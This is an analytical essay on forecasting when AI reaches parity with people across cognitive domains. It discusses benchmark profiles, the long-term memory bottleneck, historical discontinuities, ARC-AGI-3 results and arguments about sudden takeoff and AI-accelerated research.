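
| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
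| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name someone introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
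| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Find every "x" in a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's, but none of the gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. GPT-5 appeared 29 months after GPT-4, so a straight line through the two totals would reach 100 in early 2029. Lines through the scores for the three unchanged domains would never reach ten. Two models are far too few for a forecast, but they show how a rising total can hide domains that haven't improved.

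The zero for memory storage means that neither model could keep what it learned from one session to the next. Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and using the model doesn't change them. Developers work around this by including long documents or earlier conversations in the model's input each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that this one takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Another contortion is using a search tool to compensate for a model's tendency to invent facts.

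They warn that a total score can mislead, since a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. A total of 100 is also a demanding standard, because it requires mastery of everything tested, which many people with a degree lack. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year.

Nobody can check that prediction against official scores, because the project page from Hendrycks and colleagues lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still relies on the 2025 scores. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 in an agent harness to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

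#### Human test theory applied to machines

Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes how abilities correlate among people, and they may correlate differently among machines. A person who can keep a list of words in mind can usually do something similar with a series of tones, but GPT-5 got full marks for working memory in text and none for working memory in sound. A few tasks can therefore measure a broad ability more reliably in people than in models.

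*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of AGI definitions, credits the framework with fixing its domains in advance, so a developer can't pass by excelling on a favourable few. But the theory's long history doesn't validate the later choices about how to adapt the tests and weight the results. And although the framework checks coverage of many domains, it doesn't require a system's skills to transfer to new conditions.

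Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the domains equally and to testing each system only once. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on memory storage would earn nine points from the two, the same as a system with those scores reversed. Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new could count as generally intelligent, however fast it was.

Changing the list of domains can change which one reaches parity last. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same human theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement, so a system with no ability there could score at most 50%, even with full marks on everything else. Burnell and colleagues would still measure speed, but they leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware. GPT-5's three points out of ten for speed would therefore not block parity on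 their list.

Burnell and colleagues also list faculties that Hendrycks and colleagues do not treat as separate domains, such as attention and metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. They criticise earlier frameworks for incomplete coverage and weak comparisons with people, but their own framework so far contains profiles of hypothetical systems only. They found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and launched a public competition in March 2026 to fill them. Until such tests exist, a forecaster can't say how far models are from parity in those faculties, and one of them could be the last in which models match people.

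### Penalising imbalance

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten domains but changes how they combine. In place of the ordinary average, which lets strong domains make up for weak ones, Fourati uses a family of averages,

*M*(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10]^(1/*p*),

where each *s* is a domain's score between 0 and 1. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the scores), at −1 the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's measure is the average of *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

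| Model | Ordinary average | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati uses 58% as GPT-5's ordinary average, a point above the published total. GPT-5's low score on the coherence measure comes mostly from its zero for memory storage. When Fourati raised that zero to 30% and left the other scores unchanged, the coherence measure rose substantially. The formula gives a new value of about 55%, while the ordinary average would rise by only three points.

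The 24% also depends on an arbitrary number. The formula doesn't work properly with a score of zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million. Replacing them with one in a hundred would raise GPT-5's score to about 36%. Graders who award whole points can't distinguish a true zero from 1%, so the data give no reason to prefer either figure. The measure makes a severe weakness visible, but a score of 24% doesn't mean GPT-5 had covered 24% of the distance to AGI.

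In support of the measure, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, both closer to 24% than to 58%. But The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 85% on the same puzzles in April 2026. The puzzles don't test whether a model remembers last week, so such a large rise is little evidence that GPT-5.5 had become more balanced, and GPT-5's earlier match with 24% was probably a coincidence.

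### The arithmetic of the slowest domain

Suppose each of ten domains has an 80% chance of reaching parity by some date. If the domains are independent, the chance that all ten do is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 80%. A forecaster who is fairly optimistic about every domain can therefore be pessimistic or optimistic about AGI, depending only on how closely the domains are linked.

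We can estimate the intermediate cases by assuming that each domain has a normally distributed variable that determines whether AI succeeds there, and that every pair of these variables has the same correlation.

| Correlation between domains | Chance that all ten reach parity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 57% |
| 1 | 80% |

Even a correlation of 0.8 leaves a good deal of room for one domain to hold up the rest.

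The same issue affects dates. If ten domains remain, and each has the same constant chance of reaching parity every year, with an average wait of three years, the first is expected to reach parity after 3/10 of a year. The next takes another 3/9 on average, the one after that 3/8, and so on. The expected total for all ten is 3 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1), or about 8.8 years, which is 2.9 times the average for a single domain.

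On average, five of the ten domains would reach parity within 1.9 years and nine within 5.8, and the tenth would take another three years. Anyone who extrapolated from the first five would expect the rest far too soon. If all ten domains instead reached parity together after a single wait, the expected wait would be three years.

Real domains don't have equal chances of reaching parity by a given date, and the chance for all of them can't exceed the chance for the least likely one. For example, if nine domains each have a 95% chance and memory storage has 40%, the chance for all ten is about 25% when the domains are independent and at most 40% however closely they are linked.

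### Whether abilities rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Researchers measure this tendency by looking for a common factor, a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac did this in 2024 for 591 language models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests.

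Zhu analysed a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026, treating each model at each reasoning setting as a separate entry. Across the 96 entries with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair was positively correlated. A single weighted combination of the scores accounted for 79% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In people, the equivalent figure is typically 40% to 60%, so models look more uniform than we do on the tests they usually take.

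Some of this uniformity arises because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the common factor accounted for 59.6% of the variation the benchmarks share, down from 74.5%, though the interval around that drop included zero. The adjusted figure is the useful one for a buyer choosing between this month's models, but forecasters care about change over time, so for them the tendency of scores to rise together with each new generation is part of the evidence.

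One factor doesn't explain all the variation in scores. Zhu tried to predict scores on four benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work from scores on the other tests. A simple average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors had this small advantage with the best-fitting methods, but it reversed with another family of methods, so it is weak evidence for separate abilities.

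*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) suggests that the common factor in models' benchmark scores may be weakening. On four benchmarks, the main component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Reasoning models had a larger lead on hard mathematics than on recall. The first figure comes from only eight models and the second from four, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to establish that the factor weakened.

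A larger problem is that these studies leave out some cognitive domains. Zhu's 12 benchmarks cover knowledge, coding, long documents, following instructions and professional tasks. The only candidate benchmark that used images went into a side analysis because too few models had scores on it. None of the 12 tests whether a model remembers something a week later. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also warns that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The common factor is therefore good evidence that text-based abilities rise together, but not that memory storage, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero, rises with them.

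Correlation also doesn't measure how far an ability is from the human level. Two abilities can be perfectly correlated while one is far above that level and the other far below it. Zhu's 0.79 can't go in the table of correlations above, because it compares models with one another, while the table concerns whether domains reach parity by the same date.

### Uneven abilities

GPT-5.5 shows how sharply one model's results can differ between tests. When its 85% on ARC-AGI-2 was published in April 2026, it scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test that puts a model in an unfamiliar interactive environment and requires a long series of actions, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By September, ARC Prize had measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness.

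A model that ranks highly overall can also have a basic flaw. GPT-5.5 led an index combining ten tests of economically useful tasks, but it was more likely than its competitors to give wrong answers confidently, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. GPT-5 had earned none of the four points for avoiding invented facts.

Even on a single kind of work, a model's performance is uneven from one attempt to the next. METR's time horizons show this for software. By April 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of almost five hours, meaning it could complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long. But no model had an 80% horizon longer than 1.5 hours, so Opus 4.5 still failed at least a fifth of the tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Skilled people also fail at long tasks, so this gap alone doesn't prove that the model was below human level.

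Unreliability matters more in a project, because one mistake can spoil later work. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of success and nobody catches the errors, the whole project succeeds about 11% of the time. An agent that checks its own work will do better. Accumulated errors may help explain why Cotra found no AI that had organised a wedding. That project also requires several abilities at once, including remembering months of decisions.

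Learning on the job is a related weakness. A new employee picks up a company's unwritten rules over several weeks and stops repeating early mistakes. A model with fixed weights can read notes about its earlier mistakes, but its underlying tendencies stay the same. A benchmark that starts every model fresh on each problem can't measure this difference.

### Whether memory needs a new method

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort the domains where GPT-5 lost points by the kind of advance each one needs: ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a "paradigm shift" on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They conclude that ordinary work should be enough for every domain except memory storage, which needs a standard breakthrough. Khoja is also a co-author of *A Definition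 of AGI*.

Much of their case depends on weaknesses that share a cause. On a visual IQ test, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures, and with text most of them outscored most people. This suggests that the models could reason well enough but had trouble processing the images. If so, better vision would raise scores for reasoning and working memory as well as for visual processing.

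GPT-5 lost 43 points, 16 of them for visual processing, auditory processing, and working memory for images and sounds. Poor or slow perception may also be to blame for the points lost on inductive reasoning and speed, which bring the total to 25. If so, more than half of the shortfall could shrink as models get better at handling images and sound. Memory storage accounts for another ten points.

Progress on vision was already fast in 2025. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, the best OpenAI model rose from 43.8% in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, the score rose from 38.8% to 59.7%. But on IntPhys 2, which asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expected general progress to help there too, but they had no trend to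 support this. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and critic of language models, has argued that understanding of the physical world may need more fundamental advances.

Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. But a system could score 95 without reaching parity in every domain, for example with full marks in nine domains and half marks in memory storage.

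#### The case for a long wait

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put AGI about a decade away in 2025. Sceptics can defend such a date without claiming that any single obstacle is insurmountable. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum post, lists six problems as separate: planning at several levels, continual learning, learning from video, learning from little data, generalisation and reliability. If each took five years on average under the constant-chance assumption used above, and solving one didn't help with the others, it would take about 12 years on average until all six were solved.

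The post also contends that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems. That is hard to reconcile with the growth of time horizons, which depend on both planning and reliability. If the same training makes progress on several of the problems at once, they are not separate and the estimate of 12 years is too long. The sceptics' claim is strongest for continual learning, which Khoja and Hiscott agree needs something new, though they dispute how new it must be.

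Some forecasters expect AI systems to do the research and find the missing method. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls this implausible in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argues that people have worked on the problem for most of a century, and that the automated researchers would lack the basic ability to learn that children have. Later results in mathematics weaken his argument but don't refute it. AI agents settled open questions without the long-term memory he has in mind, but a computer can check a proof quickly, while showing that a system learns well over months may take months.

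#### Memory outside the model

A harness could provide memory before anyone learns to update a model's weights safely. It can save notes after each session, search them later and add the relevant ones to the model's context. Such a system could name someone it met yesterday and pass some of the tasks on which GPT-5 scored zero. Those passes would count if testers judged the whole system, as Burnell and colleagues prefer, but not under a strict reading of "a single model".

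Notes store facts better than skills. A written rule about formatting a balance sheet is easy to save, but the judgement an accountant gains from a year of working on balance sheets is much harder to write down. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module that keeps adjusting some of the model's weights in response to experience, which would be closer to how people learn. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described a similar idea and said that many candidate methods are close to existing ones. He has a stake in optimism about AI, but the suggestion at least shows that researchers have specific methods to try.

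The evidence favours treating the domains as two groups, memory storage and the other nine, rather than as ten independent domains or a single block. Text-based abilities clearly rise together, and vision and hearing seem to be improving by similar methods. The memory storage score did not change between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and progress there may depend on a separate advance. Suppose a forecaster gives the nine domains, as a block, an 85% chance of parity by some date and gives memory storage 50%. The chance of parity in all ten is 43% if the two groups are independent and 50% if they are linked as closely as possible. In that case the correlation makes little difference, and the forecast depends mostly on how soon a system will learn from experience as well as a person does.

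## How likely a sudden jump to generality is

A single advance could, within a few months, give models a working long-term memory or raise every ability at once. Forecasters who predict generality from the slowest domain usually assume instead that this domain will keep improving at roughly its past pace. To estimate the probability of a sudden advance, they need a way to measure suddenness and some idea of how often such advances happen.

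### Jumps in the history of technology

A discontinuity is a step of progress far larger than the earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last revised substantially in 2020, measures it in years:

discontinuity = (actual gain − gain the trend predicted) / old yearly rate.

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and was rising by 2 units a year. On that trend it would now be at 610. If a new invention has taken it to 800 instead, the extra 190 units equal 95 years of progress at the old rate.

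AI Impacts began with inventions it suspected of causing jumps, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and looked for measures with enough historical data. It ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. It called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point was well outside any plausible continuation of it.

| | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more | Robust jumps of 100 years or more |
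|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (out of 38) | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Ten events produced all 14 of the large, robust jumps. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

AI Impacts treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies because the researchers went looking for jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had a large, robust jump at some point in their history, which may span centuries. The study also gives two rates that are more useful for forecasting the next few years. Large, robust jumps happened about once per thousand years of trend, and they made up 1.4% of new data points.

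These two rates lead to very different answers for AI. Seventeen models set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between December 2021 and December 2025. The chance of a large jump in those four years would be 0.4% at a rate of 0.1% a year, but 21% at a rate of 1.4% per record. Neither rate transfers well to AI. The yearly rate includes long stretches of history in which little happened. The rate per record gives a new AI model, which may appear a few months after the last one, the same chance of a large jump as a record-breaking bridge, which may appear after decades.

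The definition also makes large jumps rare in any field that already moves fast. If the time horizon of AI models doubles every four months, a ten-year jump is 30 doublings at once, or roughly a billion-fold increase. A three-year jump would matter to someone forecasting AGI, but the study doesn't count jumps of that size.

The study includes two AI trends, chess and image recognition. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by ten years between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, did not cause a ten-year jump in image recognition either. The winning error rate in its contest was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% with AlexNet. That is a jump of about three years, based on a trend defined by only one earlier year. A count of ten-year jumps would therefore leave out AlexNet, even though it redirected the whole field.

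### Thresholds and changes of pace

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains some of the large jumps by thresholds. Planes got steadily faster after 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one first flew the required distance of about 1,600 miles without landing. Its average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner, so the record reflected years of gradual improvement in a single jump. If the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships in speed.

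If AGI means parity in *all* domains, it could also arrive on a particular day without a jump in any single ability. Someone who tracked each domain separately could see it coming. Grace makes a similar point about the first intercontinental missile. In 1957, it cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Rocket speeds had been growing faster than plane speeds, so someone who tracked both could have predicted the leap.

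Whether an advance counts as a jump can depend on the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a huge advance for short messages, which had taken more than a week by ship. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

New technologies also often change the pace of progress more than the level. The highest temperature at which any material was known to superconduct rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until a new class of materials appeared in the late 1980s, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. A forecaster who watches only for jumps would miss much of this effect.

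### Steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Language models made a small jump in 2024, and their pace of improvement also rose. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, at 130.0 on the ECI. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came twelve weeks later and scored 135.9, a gain of 5.9 points. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the earlier pace at about 8 points a year, which would have produced a gain of 1.8 points in that time. The other 4.1 points were equal to about half a year of progress at that pace. At the later pace of about 15 points a year, the expected gain would have been about 3.5 points, and the remaining 2.4 points were equal to only about two months of progress.

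Even the half-year figure is uncertain, because individual models' scores from that period have margins of several points. The lead also didn't last, as an ordinary model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had reached 135.2 by December. The change of pace mattered more than the initial step. Progress at 15 points a year instead of 8 adds almost a year's worth of old-rate progress every year, so the faster pace had contributed more within about seven months.

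GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize described as a step change, barely stands out on the index. Lee gives it 166 points, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At the recent pace, two points is at most about seven weeks of progress. A jump equal to ten years of progress would need 150 points, more than four times the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Astra.

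However, the ECI might not show a jump to generality, because it measures only the abilities its benchmarks test. For example, a new method that let a model remember months of work would not raise its scores on tests that start every problem afresh. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field. Nor does a high score guarantee general competence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models that later led the index, and four others, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee.

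### ARC-AGI-3

The most striking recent candidate for a jump comes from a benchmark that tests an ability earlier ones mostly ignored. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes a set of small puzzle games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The games come with no instructions or stated goal, so a model has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. People can solve every game, and the designers tried to avoid anything that depends on language or culture.

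The table gives scores on the standard harness, which has the same minimal interface for every company's models. ARC Prize published the Opus 4.8 score in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the Opus 5 score in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the Astra score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.50% | −5.3 |
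| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1 June | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% | 0.5 |

Astra was roughly in line with the trend since March when progress is measured in log-odds, which correct for the S-shaped course of benchmark scores. The record gained 4.5 units in the four months to 24 July and 1.4 units in the six weeks from then to 3 September, or roughly one unit a month in both periods. In percentage points, the record rose by about 7 a month in the first period and about 24 a month in the second, which makes Astra look like a jump worth three months of earlier progress.

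That regularity is only suggestive. It depends on three scores, and the one from June doesn't fit. The record gained about half a unit a month until Opus 4.8 and almost two units a month between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. ARC Prize also had little time to test Opus 5 and used only one effort setting, "High", so a higher setting might have moved the middle point. Around early June, ARC Prize also changed its standard prompt to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next. It did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost, so some of the rise since March may come from the new prompt.

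#### What the score measures

The score isn't a share of problems solved, so log-odds lack their usual meaning. According to *VISTA* (2026), which presents a different harness for the same games, a completed level earns

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²),

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is a typical number for people who completed the level on their first try. An unfinished level earns nothing. The game's score is an average in which the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

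Because the scoring squares efficiency, a model that needs twice as many actions as a person keeps only 25% of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. In a six-level game, a model that finished every level at that pace would score 25%, while one that finished only the first three levels as efficiently as a person would score 29%. If the slower model cut its actions from twice the human number to 1.2 times, its score would rise from 25% to 69% without its completing any more levels. That is a gain of 1.9 units of log-odds, or two months of the apparent trend.

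OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A score of 62.7% may therefore already be above the human average, though ARC Prize measured it on a different set of games.

#### The effect of the harness

On the day Astra came out, ARC Prize also tested it on a harness that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories. Astra's best score there was 99.9%. At the effort setting where it had scored 62.7% without this harness, it scored 98.6%, a difference of 3.7 units of log-odds. This change of software raised the score by as much as more than three months of the trend. OpenAI had reported in July that the same two features raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

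The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. On that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. The article also reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If so, a model from July already had much of the ability needed, and better software allowed it to use that ability.

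Astra did not improve by a similar amount elsewhere. The Next Web reports that its initial score on the Intelligence Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, was the same as that of the model it replaced. ARC Prize considers the ARC-AGI-3 result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The result is therefore evidence that a model's score in a neglected domain can go from almost nothing to the human level in about five months, but not evidence of a jump in every domain.

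### Emergent abilities

Researchers had argued before about sudden gains as models get larger. Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some arithmetic tests, for example, GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero up to a certain model size, then rose sharply.

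Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from how the models were scored. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with probability *p*. If only fully correct answers get credit, its score is *p*⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
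|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

A model's ability can improve steadily while its test score stays near zero and then shoots up. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they gave partial credit on arithmetic, the sudden gains mostly became smooth.

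Later work supported parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tests, models stayed at chance until their prediction error in training fell below a certain level, even under smoother scoring. But *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) showed that briefly training smaller models on the task made the ability appear earlier, which in some cases allowed the researchers to predict when a larger model would acquire it.

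A sudden visible change can matter even when the underlying improvement is smooth. A customer who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with only four of its five digits right. But a forecaster who tracks partial credit may get some warning of the change.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the two researchers who made the olympiad bet, disagree about whether such warnings will exist. Yudkowsky expects AI to go abruptly from mattering little to being far beyond people. He compares this to human evolution. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and have a similar design, yet only humans built cities and spacecraft. He also compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes slightly less than one more and explodes if it causes slightly more.

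In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues that someone will build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first. If the powerful version would be worth trillions of dollars, the worse one would already be worth a great deal, and companies would have invested until the easy gains were gone. He rejects the comparison with the jump from chimpanzees to humans because evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That would still be extremely fast, but there would be several years of obvious warning.

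The historical jumps partly support Christiano. Several happened where few people had been trying to improve the measure, whereas companies now spend enormous sums on improving AI. Nuclear weapons are the main counterexample. Grace observes that by the time scientists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale, and that a bomb needs a critical mass to work at all. An undiscovered method of learning could be more like the bomb than like faster ships.

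#### The olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky found it hard to turn their views into a bet. Many of their predictions differ only for the period shortly before AI transforms the world, when winning money would be of little use. They settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad instead. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded his probability of an AI gold medal by 2025 as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. Christiano gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at an olympiad in that period.

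Christiano also worked out in advance how much credit each would deserve. If the probabilities were exactly 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky, an AI winning gold would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of two. No AI winning gold would favour Christiano by a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1. Yudkowsky had made the bolder claim, so he stood to gain more credit from being right.

AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 without solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky's forecast for the medal was clearly better than Christiano's, and also better than those of the 2022 tournament's participants. Christiano had written beforehand that gold without the hardest problem would shift his views in the same direction as solving that problem would, but by less. Some commenters questioned whether the result met every condition of the bet, while others thought AI clearly had the ability by the deadline.

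The bet tested the speed of AI progress much more than its suddenness. Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver standard in 2024, gold followed in 2025, and several systems earned perfect scores in 2026. That is fast progress, but each result was a sign that the next was coming. Christiano's odds were too low, which is a reason to expect faster progress than he did, but weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the decisive step will come without warning.

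### A new paradigm

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for clues about future AI, made a more specific argument for a jump in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He doesn't expect today's language models to become AGI, however large they get. He argues that much of their ability comes from imitating what people have written, whereas people can enter an unfamiliar field and build up new knowledge over years.

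The human brain is proof that some learning algorithm can produce general intelligence. Byrnes thinks the algorithm is fairly simple, because the genome has limited room to describe it and much of the cortex seems to apply a similar method to very different tasks. He expects early attempts to look worse than language models and attract little attention until researchers find the missing pieces. Once the method starts to do anything impressive, he guesses that reaching superhuman ability could take between zero and 30 more person-years of work, with the chips, data centres and software tools already in place.

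If Byrnes is right, trends in language model performance are almost useless for predicting when AGI will arrive. His argument is also directly relevant to long-term memory, the domain where AI will most likely match people last.

The usual reply is that new methods need years of refinement. The transformer appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022. Reasoning models brought a gain equal to half a year of progress, not a decade. Byrnes could answer that both were improvements to one family of systems and that the next method would have far more computing power available. The history of AI has no clear example of the short interval he describes, but no earlier method arrived with so much hardware already in place.

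Results from 2026 weaken his premise about language models without refuting it. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions needed to learn a game to keep distinguishing people from AI. But it reports that Astra, on the harness that preserves the model's reasoning, used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. Language models can evidently work out new rules efficiently within one session, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether they can accumulate such knowledge over months.

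### AI that speeds up AI research

A jump could also come from the existing method if AI systems did enough of the research that improves them. Suppose each unit of progress speeds up research enough to produce a further *f* units. The total is then 1 + *f* + *f*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *f*) as long as *f* is below 1. Progress doubles when *f* is 0.5 and is ten times as large when *f* is 0.9. When *f* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and each round produces at least as much progress as the last until something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits it. This illustration leaves out how long each round takes, but it shows why a gradual rise in *f* could cause a sudden jump.

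Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, which means *f* in the illustration is still below 1. That is compatible with a considerable speed-up, such as the faster growth METR found in Anthropic's internal scores. *f* could also rise as models improve.

In the same month, a group of more than 20 researchers warned that AI progress could become uncontrollable within years. The Brazilian magazine Exame reports that in some of their tentative extrapolations, AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations have the same weaknesses as the time horizons discussed earlier, and automating a long project is different from choosing which projects are worth doing.

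More recent signs suggest that the loop is getting stronger. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach the "High" level for self-improvement in the company's safety framework. In the 2025 version of that framework, "High" was roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical", the level for fully automated research, was much higher.

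The main reply is that research has steps AI can't easily shorten. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and the remaining 20% took as long as before, research would go only five times as fast. Large training runs take weeks and have to share a limited supply of chips, and new ideas may get harder to find. These limits make an explosion within days unlikely, but research at five times the speed would still produce five years of progress in one year.

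The loop might also improve AI most in domains where it already does well. Automated researchers would bring parity in all domains much closer only if they also solved long-term memory, where results take longer to check.

### Giving the jump its own probability

Extending a trend leaves out sudden jumps, and simply widening the forecast's interval hides how much of the probability comes from them. A clearer method is to estimate the chances of gradual progress and of a sudden jump separately, then combine them.

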